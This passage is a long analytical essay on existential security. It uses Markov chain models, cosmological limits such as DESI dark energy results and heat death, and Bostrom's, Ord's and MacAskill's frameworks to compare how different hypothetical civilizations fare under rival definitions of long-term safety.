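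Bostrom also considers the shutdown of a simulation, which is harder to plan for. If our world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it could turn it off, and no shelter or distant colony would protect anybody inside. We also have no way to study the simulators' motives. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' method covers unknown hazards, so in principle it puts an upper bound on this risk too, but only if the past 200,000 years really took place and the chance of a shutdown has not increased since. The method does not account for simulators who would lose interest, or run out of computing power, once their subjects had filled a galaxy.

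### How long the universe will be usable

Even a civilization that escaped all these dangers would eventually run out of energy. *A Dying Universe* (Adams and Laughlin, 1997) traces the future of stars, galaxies and black holes over immense periods.

Within roughly ten trillion years, galaxies will use up the gas that forms new stars, and after about 100 trillion years ordinary stars will have stopped shining. White dwarfs, neutron stars and black holes will remain, and a civilization might draw energy from them for far longer. The largest black holes will take around 10¹⁰⁰ years to evaporate.

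Smaller remnants may disappear sooner. TribLive's *End of universe sooner than once thought, research says* reports a 2025 calculation by Dutch scientists that would bring the end of the universe forward from 10¹¹⁰⁰ to 10⁷⁸ years, because the remnants of stars would slowly evaporate. The final condition is heat death, in which the universe would still contain energy, but spread too evenly for anyone to use.

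The expansion of the universe also limits how much energy a civilization can reach. Dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, is carrying distant galaxies away so fast that a ship leaving today at almost the speed of light could never reach those more than about 16 billion light years away. If dark energy stays constant, galaxies will keep crossing this limit.

Recent observations have raised doubts about whether dark energy is constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies to reconstruct how fast the universe expanded at different times. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* summarizes its March 2025 results, based on nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars. On their own, these data disagree with constant dark energy by 2.3 sigma, a measure of how unlikely such a disagreement is to arise by chance. The disagreement rises to 3.1 sigma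 when the data are combined with measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Adding supernovae as well gives 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the supernova catalogue. Physicists usually require 5 sigma before they claim a discovery.

The evidence since then has been mixed. Mosregtoday's *Иллюзия новой физики* describes a study by Samsuzzaman Afroz and Suvodip Mukherjee, who found that the signal became much weaker when they allowed for a slight mismatch between one of the supernova catalogues and DESI's distances. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a 2026 result has moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. But Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a different 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard theory either. DESI has now mapped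 more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and its team expects to finish the full analysis in 2027.

If dark energy faded to nothing, the expansion of the universe would stop accelerating and a civilization could eventually reach more galaxies. If dark energy went further and began to pull the universe together, everything could collapse in a Big Crunch, which Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a remote possibility. Don Page, in *The Lifetime of the Universe*, used earlier observations and an assumption about how dark energy can change to calculate that the universe will last at least 26 billion more years. None of these outcomes would matter much to a civilization planning for the next billion years.

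Heat death would not be premature in Bostrom's sense, so a civilization that had fulfilled its potential by then would have succeeded. Security "for ever" therefore only has to last as long as the universe is usable. A constant risk would be acceptable if it were close enough to zero, as in Aird's example.

But the time available may still be enormous. Keeping the total risk at 1% until the stars go out would require a constant risk of about one in 100 trillion per century. Keeping it at 1% until the largest black holes evaporated would require one in 10¹⁰⁰ per century. If the universe collapsed in a Big Crunch in 26 billion years, one in 26 billion per century would be enough. Surviving to the end would therefore be easier, but people would have far less time to fulfil their potential.

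## A classification of end states by how they can be left

A civilization will either settle into one condition or keep moving between several. Researchers have listed the possible outcomes, mostly sorting them by technology, value or growth. For security, it matters more whether a civilization can leave a condition and where it would go next.

### Bostrom's families and classes

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families. The first is extinction. The second is recurrent collapse, where advanced civilization repeatedly falls and rises again. The third is a plateau, where technology levels off at or moderately above its present level. The fourth is posthumanity, where technological or economic development radically changes the human condition. Enormous increases in population, lifespan or people's control over their experiences would count,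 even if human biology stayed the same.

The four classes in his 2012 paper cover only existential catastrophes, so they leave out every future that goes well.

| Outcome | Family in 2009 | Class in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Extinction | Human extinction |
| Civilization collapses and never recovers | Mentioned, but not a family | Permanent stagnation |
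| Civilization keeps collapsing and recovering | Recurrent collapse | Permanent stagnation |
| Technology stops far below its limits | Plateau | Permanent stagnation |
| Humanity reaches maturity in a terrible, permanent form | Posthumanity | Flawed realization |
| Humanity reaches maturity in good condition, then loses its prospects | Posthumanity at first | Subsequent ruination |
| Humanity reaches maturity and fulfils its potential | Posthumanity | None |

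The two lists are fairly similar for civilizations that fail early. They differ most for advanced civilizations, because the 2009 families are not defined by value, so a flourishing galaxy and an economy of unconscious machines would both count as posthuman.

They also draw the line between a plateau and an advanced civilization in different places. Suppose people live for a thousand years, but their technology has permanently stopped advancing far below its limits. They would be posthuman by the 2009 definition and permanently stagnant by the 2012 one.

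### Lists that include a civilization's history

Neither list gives much detail on how a civilization reaches its final condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) cites work by Baum and colleagues (2019) on the trajectories of civilization, which allows for catastrophes that fundamentally change civilization's course without ending human life. The paper adds that the length of a collapse and the chance of recovery are separate, since people might recover even from a very long collapse. Two equally destructive catastrophes could lead to very different futures if only one permanently destroyed people's knowledge and their ability to cooperate and rebuild.

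*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) describes ten future civilizations to work out what signs of their technology astronomers might detect. Three are stable and no longer growing, two have collapsed and rebuilt themselves to last, one swings between growth and collapse, four are still growing, and none is extinct. Bostrom's families would not separate the two rebuilt civilizations from ones that had never collapsed.

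Whether a civilization is growing at a given moment may be a poor guide to how it will end. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) reports 200 simulations of each scenario over 1,000 years. Of the four growing civilizations, Big Brother collapsed nearly ten times on average and Sword of Damocles about 4.5 times. A third, Deus Ex Machina, showed no sign of imminent collapse in the 2024 description, but in the simulations it collapsed after about 689 years on average.

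Two of the stable civilizations, Golden Age and Out of Eden, never collapsed in any run. Even if the model is right, this is only limited evidence that they are permanent. The runs for each scenario total 2,000 centuries, and if the chance of collapse were 0.15% a century, there would be a 5% chance of no collapse in that time. At that rate, a civilization would last only about 67,000 years on average.

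### A model with three states

To compare these states, we need the probability of moving from each one to every other. A Markov chain is a list of states together with these probabilities. It assumes that once we know the current state exactly, learning about the past doesn't change the probabilities of what happens next, as the textbook chapter *Markov Chains* explains.

LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* illustrates this with a drunk man on a street with five corners, where his home is at one end and a bar is at the other. At each corner in between, he is equally likely to walk left or right. Once he reaches home or the bar, he stays there, so both are absorbing states. The corners in between are *transient* states, which he will eventually leave for good. If he starts at the corner next to his home, he has a 75% chance of ending up there, and he walks three blocks on average before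 he stops.

*existential risk modelling with continuous time markov*, an online introduction, uses a related method in which changes can happen at any moment. It begins with a model of hospital patients who can be healthy, sick or dead, in which death is the only absorbing state.

Suppose a civilization starts in a state of acute risk. Each century it has a 2% chance of becoming secure, a 1% chance of ruin (an existential catastrophe), and a 97% chance of remaining at acute risk. Assume for now that it can never leave security or ruin.

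Let *p* be the chance that it ends up secure. It may become secure in the first century, or it may still be at acute risk and have the same chance *p* as before. So

*p* = 0.02 + 0.97*p*,

which gives *p* = 2/3. Similarly, if *t* is the average number of centuries before it leaves acute risk, then *t* = 1 + 0.97*t*, which gives about 33 centuries.

The chance of ending up secure, *p*, depends only on the ratio between the chances of reaching security and of ruin in each century. Doubling the chance of reaching security to 4% a century raises *p* to 80%, and so does halving the chance of ruin to 0.5%. But the period of acute risk lasts 20 centuries on average in the first case and 40 in the second.

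If a secure civilization instead has a 0.001% chance of ruin each century, its security still lasts ten million years on average, but ruin becomes the only absorbing state.

| Time since the start | Still at acute risk | Secure | Ruined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| 10,000 years | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| 1 million years | practically nil | 60% | 40% |
| 10 million years | practically nil | 25% | 75% |
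| 100 million years | practically nil | 0.003% | practically certain |

The leak from the secure state has little effect over the first million years, but over a billion years it largely determines whether the civilization survives. The civilization's average lifetime is about 6.7 million years, counting the histories that never reach security.

If a secure civilization falls back into acute risk instead of ruin, it may become secure again, which raises its average lifetime to about 20 million years, but ruin is still certain in the end.

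If a secure civilization's risk of ruin starts at 0.001% per century and falls by a tenth each century, as in Ord's schedule, the civilization has a 99.99% chance of never being ruined. Ruin remains possible in every century, so security is not an absorbing state in this case, but most civilizations that reach it never leave it.

### Whether every society must settle

LibreTexts proves that a system with a finite number of states will end up in an absorbing state, one it cannot leave, with probability 1 if it can reach such a state from every other state. For some number of steps, *m*, the system has a chance of being absorbed within *m* steps wherever it starts. If its chance of avoiding absorption for *m* steps is at most *q*, which is less than 1, its chance of avoiding it for 2*m* steps is at most *q*², for 3*m* steps *q*³, and so on towards zero.

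Finnveden and colleagues make a similar argument about society. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, we should expect it to enter one given enough time. They consider this a solid reason to expect that society will eventually stabilize some of its features.

The argument doesn't establish which state a society will settle in. If a society has a 0.1% chance each century of founding a permanent good order and a 1% chance of going extinct, it is certain to reach one of these states eventually, but there is about a 91% chance that it will be extinction.

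It can also fail if the chance of settling declines. Suppose the chance is 3% in the first century and falls by a tenth each century after that. The society then has a 74% chance of never settling. Even a fixed chance may be too small to matter before the universe becomes unusable. At one in a billion per century, a society has only a 1% chance of settling within a billion years.

The argument can also fail if the number of states is unlimited. If the drunk man's street had no bar and went on forever, and he walked away from home two times out of three, he might never get home. His chance of ever getting there would be one in two if he started one corner away, and only about one in a thousand from ten corners away. A civilization whose knowledge could grow without limit, as Deutsch believes is possible, might similarly keep moving away from disaster.

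Finnveden and colleagues partly anticipate the case where the chance of reaching a stable state declines. They say that if many stable states are fairly likely now, and all of them later become permanently very unlikely, some minimal stabilization must already have happened. This seems right, but it weakens the conclusion, because a society that had made itself permanently open would then count as having stabilized.

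Bostrom discusses a different argument, that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must either stop in one state forever or return to earlier states. He uses this to explain why a cyclical view of history can seem natural, but rejects that view of the actual world because the universe began a finite time ago.

The argument would not make a civilization secure, because a repeating history could include the same disasters each time. It also requires fixed rules, since a system affected by chance can revisit its states in no particular order. The wait for a repeat may also be immense. A hundred on-off switches have about 10³⁰ possible settings, and trying them all at one per second would take about three trillion times the age of the universe.

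### Whether cycles of collapse must end

Bostrom's argument that cycles of collapse and recovery would eventually end is closer to the theorem. Suppose that in each cycle humanity has a 10% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of breaking through to a much higher level of technology. Humanity then has an 11% chance of still collapsing and recovering after ten cycles, and about a one in 70,000 chance after fifty. Bostrom accepts that his phrase "never-ending cycle" isn't literally true. He uses it to mean a very long series that ends in extinction before humanity reaches technological maturity.

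In this example, humanity is equally likely to leave the cycle by extinction or by a breakthrough. But earlier civilizations may have used up the most accessible fuels and ores. If the chance of a breakthrough halves with each cycle while the chance of extinction stays at 10%, humanity's overall chance of breaking through falls from 50% to 17%.

Predicting civilization's future then requires knowing how many times it has collapsed before, as well as its present state. We could restore the Markov property by treating "rebuilt once", "rebuilt twice" and so on as separate states. But the list of states might then be infinite, in which case the theorem would no longer apply automatically.

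Bostrom also asks why we find ourselves in the first cycle if civilizations commonly go through many. If a typical history had a hundred cycles with equal populations, only 1% of people would live in the first one. He suggests that extinction or transformation may therefore be more likely than they otherwise seem. The argument assumes that we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from everyone who ever lives, which philosophers dispute.

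### Sorting states by their exits

Extinction comes closest to being strictly absorbing. But Bostrom thinks another intelligent species might conceivably evolve on Earth after humans died out, though this is far from certain and would be less likely if the great apes died too. He still counts every premature human extinction as an existential catastrophe, partly because the new species might have little that we value.

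Engineered regimes are nearly absorbing. A machine-run institution might have only a tiny chance of failing each century, but it could still fail through drift, an unforeseen physical event or contact with aliens. A collapse that leaves survivors with a remote chance of rebuilding is also nearly absorbing.

A state can look permanent even when its end is certain. *A knowledge-based model of civilization under climate change* (2020) simulates a civilization that loses some of its knowledge over time and is sensitive to temperature. Under one set of assumptions, it collapses only after 280,000 years. The paper calls this civilization "metastable", because it lasts a very long time but is doomed unless something outside the model changes.

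Other societies are stable in only some features. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution whose values only certain people can change. They think it could be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. Suppose a permanent constitution lets three parties take turns in government. No party's rule is an absorbing state, but the society never leaves the set of three. Whether a society has settled therefore depends on how finely we describe it.

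A civilization can also be politically stable while its technology keeps changing. Bostrom mentions Francis Fukuyama's claim that liberal democracy is the final form of government. He points out that this could be true even if technology went on to transform the human condition.

The end states in the last group are open-ended. An open society that keeps correcting its mistakes has no final state, and people are supposed to leave the long reflection when they finish it. Posthumanity also belongs here unless something makes it permanent. Bostrom notes that a posthuman civilization could return to a human condition, although the yearly chance of this might decline over time. An open-ended society can last forever only if its chance of falling into a bad permanent state shrinks fast enough.

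### Dispersal beyond coordination

Few lists of end states separately include a civilization that has scattered too widely ever to act together again. Finnveden and colleagues count this as a form of lock-in, and Bostrom mentions irreversible splintering as one cause of a flawed realization. But dispersal fixes only one feature of the future, the lack of global coordination, and leaves nearly everything else open.

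Suppose ten independent settlements each follow the three-state model without the leak, so that each has a two in three chance of ending up secure. The chance that all ten end up secure is under 2%, and the chance that all ten are ruined is about one in 59,000. In the other 98% of cases, some end up secure and others ruined, so no single label would fit the whole civilization.

Dispersal could protect people against a worldwide dictatorship, but it would also prevent the secure settlements from rescuing the rest. At first, the settlements might still reunite by treaty or conquest. If dark energy stays constant, however, the expansion of the universe will eventually carry settlements that are far enough apart beyond the reach of each other's signals, making their separation as permanent as extinction.

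## The rival tests of security applied to the same civilizations

Two people can agree about every probability in a civilization's future and still disagree about whether it is secure, because they may define security differently. Any definition has to choose:

1. between risk per century and total risk
2. between an infinite future and a finite one
3. between objective chance and the best judgement that the available evidence allows
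4. between protecting survival and protecting potential
5. between a condition that a civilization is in and a course of development that it follows

### Who chooses what

Ord gives the fullest definition of existential security. The closest ideas from other writers are Bostrom's sustainable trajectory, the stability that Finnveden and colleagues describe, and MacAskill's viatopia.

| Choice | Ord | Bostrom | Finnveden and colleagues | MacAskill |
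|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per century or total | Total | Total | Neither: the chance that a feature of society persists | Neither: the expected value of the future |
| Infinite or finite future | Works for both | Finite | Finite | Left open |
| Chance or evidence | Evidence | Evidence | A very well-informed observer | Left open |
| Survival or potential | Potential | Potential | Neither: any feature, good or bad | Potential, to a higher standard |
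| Condition or course | Condition | Course | Condition | Course |

Bostrom's concern with total risk is clearest in maxipok, his rule of thumb that we should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He warns against confusing it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is best. Since vacuum decay could always happen without warning, anyone who followed maximin would have to act as if the world were about to end and enjoy the time left.

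The future he describes is finite but enormous. He estimates that a civilization starting from one planet would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually control. It might also do best to save most of its energy until the universe is older and colder, when computers could do more with it. A civilization that died out after a billion years might therefore have used very little of what it could have.

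Potential matters to MacAskill too, but a viatopia must also have a good chance of leading to a near-best future, and reaching such a future is much harder than avoiding catastrophe. In his essay for Forethought, he compares viatopia to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do with their life. This makes viatopia a course of development, like Bostrom's trajectory.

A civilization in a dangerous period can pass a test of its trajectory but fail a test of its current condition. If it faces a 5% risk this century and practically none afterwards, it is on a sustainable trajectory, since it has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But it hasn't yet reached Ord's place of safety, where risk is already low.

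### When risk falls and nothing has changed

Whether we measure objective chance or judge by the evidence can change the verdict on a civilization. Suppose the risk is the same in every century, and scientists have narrowed it down to two possibilities, 1% and 0.001%, which they consider equally likely. Their estimate for the first century is the average, about 0.5%. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is

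S(n) = ½ × 0.99ⁿ + ½ × 0.99999ⁿ.

After 1,000 centuries, the first term is about 0.00002 and the second is still 0.495. The civilization therefore has about an even chance of lasting that long, and nearly all of that chance comes from the safer case.

| Centuries survived | Chance of getting this far | Judged chance that the risk is 1% | Judged risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.5% |
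| 100 | 68% | 27% | 0.27% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.7% | 0.008% |
| 1,000 | 49.5% | 0.004% | 0.001% |

The judged risk has fallen nearly 500-fold, although nobody has made the world safer. Something similar may happen with released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. Perhaps each prisoner's chance of reoffending stays the same, but the incorrigible ones soon return to prison, so those still free are increasingly the reformed ones.

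Over long periods, the lowest plausible rate matters most. The online essay *the discount rate is not zero* cites a version of this result by the climate economist Martin Weitzman, who was studying how much less to value benefits that arrive later. High rates have almost no effect on the calculation after a while, and uncertainty about the low rate reduces the answer only once, by a constant factor, which is a half in the example. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the initial 0.5% as a constant rate, which would give only a 0.7% chance of surviving 1,000 centuries.

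The same reasoning applies to a continuous range of possible rates. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou, who weighted each possible rate by its probability. For one weighting, in which low rates are more likely than high ones and the average is *k*, the chance of surviving for a time *t* is 1/(1 + *kt*). If *k* is 1% per century, a civilization has a 9% chance of surviving 1,000 centuries, and its judged risk by then is 0.09% per century. The judged risk keeps falling roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow to prevent a catastrophe over an endless future.

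Suppose the civilization with two possible rates needs to last only 2,000 centuries, and we call it secure if its total risk is below 10%. At the start its judged total risk is 51%, so it isn't secure. If it survives to the halfway point, the judged risk for the rest of its future is only 1%, so it counts as secure. Someone who knew the true rate would have given the same verdict both times, secure if the rate was 0.001% per century and insecure if it was 1%.

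A civilization can't plan to become secure just by waiting for its judged risk to fall. Only a civilization that survives will reach the lower figure, and at the start there was about an even chance that it would die out first.

### Caves and informed observers

Bostrom defends the evidential kind of risk with the example of an empty cave. If you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there, the cave is unsafe in the sense that matters for your decision, and you should stay out if the expected harm of going in outweighs the benefit. Once you look inside and find no lion, the cave becomes safe in this sense, although nothing in it has changed.

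Risk in this sense therefore depends on when people assess it. Bostrom suggests that earlier generations may not have been unreasonable to fear that the end was near when a plague spread or a comet came close. By that standard they faced a substantial existential risk, and later astronomers reduced the part from harmless comets just by learning more about them.

Ord makes the same choice in *The Precipice*. He argues that we can't estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from long-run frequencies, because every such catastrophe is unprecedented until it is too late. He uses "probability" to mean the degree of belief that humanity should have, given its best evidence. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, and specified that they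 meant objective probabilities.

The well-informed observer whom Finnveden and colleagues imagine would know what was in the cave and, in the example with two rates, which one was correct. The scientists could then say there was a 50% chance that she would put the risk at 0.001%. This is more informative than an average of 0.5%, which hides the difference between not knowing the facts and knowing them but being unable to predict events.

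Purely physical chance would be much less useful. Greaves notes that if the laws of physics are deterministic, the probability of the actual future is always 1. Any civilization that was going to survive would then have been perfectly safe all along, even during the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war in that crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves thinks a theory of human and political affairs might recognize such chances, but it is unclear which theory to use, so she tentatively prefers to rely on evidence.

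A different problem is that learning about a catastrophe can look like a catastrophe. Suppose people under a dictatorship think there is a 10% chance that it is permanent. The future is worth 100 if they escape and nothing if they don't, so its expected value is 90. If they then discover that nobody can ever overthrow the regime, the expected value drops to zero. Greaves avoids calling the discovery a catastrophe by considering only what it would cause. Finding out the truth doesn't strengthen the regime, so on her preferred calculation the expected value is still 90.

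The same correction should apply to evidence that a civilization is safe. Surviving 1,000 centuries is such evidence, but it does not make the civilization any safer.

### Whether a civilization can be secure without knowing it

If security depends on objective chance, a civilization can be secure without knowing it. The civilization with two possible rates might face the lower rate from the beginning and have no way to tell.

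This can happen even if security depends on evidence. Bostrom's standard is what an ideally reasonable observer would believe, and real people may overlook what their own evidence shows or have different evidence. Greaves accepts that her definition is relative to whoever is judging, so a civilization could be secure on its scientists' evidence but not on the public's.

Doubts about what is valuable have a similar effect. Bostrom says that even if people know exactly what will happen, the outcome can be an existential risk if they reasonably judge that it might be terrible. A society about to replace itself with machines would face such a risk if it couldn't tell whether the machines were conscious, even if they were in fact conscious and very happy.

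A civilization that doesn't know it is secure may also make itself less secure. Suppose the scientists who don't know which of two rates is true can use a technology that would eliminate all later risk but has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. By their estimate, it would raise their chance of surviving 1,000 centuries from 49.5% to 95%, so it is reasonable to use it. But if the true rate is 0.001% per century, they already had a 99% chance, and using the technology raises their risk from 1% to 5%. If they could find out the true rate first and use the technology only if they needed it, their estimated chance of surviving would be 97%.

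### Six civilizations compared

The figures below are invented, and other figures would give other verdicts. Assume that an informed observer would agree with them:

- A *benevolent singleton* governs well and nobody can overthrow it, but accidents give it a constant extinction risk of one in a million per century.
- A *permanent dictatorship* keeps everyone in misery, with practically no chance of extinction or escape.
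- *Rival powers* with mature technology can't destroy one another, but there is a 70% chance that they will waste nearly all their resources on competition for ever. Otherwise they will agree to a treaty and reach a near-best future.
- A *society that blocks new technology* lives happily on Earth, with an extinction risk of one in a billion per century until the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.
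- An *open-ended society* has a 1% risk this century, which falls by a tenth in each later century.
- A *viatopia* has an extinction risk of 0.01% per century for 100 centuries. It then has a 70% chance of choosing a near-best future and a 30% chance of choosing a dismal one, and either would last.

A civilization passes the first test if its extinction risk this century is below 0.1%, and the second if it has a 90% chance of lasting a billion years. It passes Ord's and Bostrom's tests if it has a 90% chance of avoiding every kind of existential catastrophe over those billion years. It passes the stability test if its main features will very probably last for millions of years. It passes the last test, which uses MacAskill's looser definition of viatopia, if its expected value is at least half that of the best feasible future.

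| Civilization | Low risk this century | Lasts a billion years | Ord's security | Bostrom's sustainable trajectory | Stability, as Finnveden and colleagues define it | MacAskill's viatopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent singleton | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Permanent dictatorship | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rival powers | Yes | Yes | No | No | Borders only | No |
| Society that blocks new technology | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Probably not |
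| Open-ended society | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Viatopia | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

This century, the singleton's risk is 10,000 times lower than the open-ended society's. But the open-ended society has a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, while the singleton has only about a one in 22,000 chance because its risk never falls. The singleton still counts as stable because it has a 99% chance of lasting a million years. If it reduced its risk to one in a billion per century, it would have a 99% chance of lasting a billion years.

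The dictatorship passes the tests of persistence but fails the tests of value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a similar regime that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops all farming for decades and everyone dies. They say the worst of the damage came when the regime took over, whereas someone concerned only with survival would say the eruption was the catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also consider a regime that leaves a slight chance of escape. If the chance is 5%, the takeover destroys 95% of the future's expected value, and closing the last escape route would destroy the rest. Both events are existential catastrophes by their definition, so even people living under a terrible regime may have something left to protect. Escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", their term for an event that greatly increases expected value.

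The rival powers will survive, but probably at a fraction of their potential. Bostrom points out that rivalry can be very wasteful even without war, because the sides spend heavily on arms and miss opportunities to work together. Their division has already reduced their expected value by about 70%, which is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a loss of half, but not if it is a loss of 90%.

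The society that blocks new technology has a 99% chance of lasting a billion years and almost no chance of lasting two billion, so whether it passes the survival test depends on how long a future the test covers. It fails Bostrom's test because he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, while Ord's verdict depends on how much potential the society gave up. Bostrom also suggests that constant surveillance and chemical manipulation of people's brains could make such a regime impossible to overthrow. If the ban required those methods, it would be harder to believe that people were happy.

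The viatopia qualifies because its expected value is about 69% of the best feasible value, but its total existential risk is about 31%, far too high to meet Ord's or Bostrom's standard. It also isn't stable, since people are supposed to leave it.

Ordinary citizens might have to answer differently from the informed observer. Suppose people in the open-ended society think it equally likely that their risk is falling by a tenth each century and that it is stuck at 1%. They would then put their chance of lasting a billion years at only 45%, and so fail a test that they pass in the table. They would have to survive for about 23,000 years before their own evidence supported a pass.
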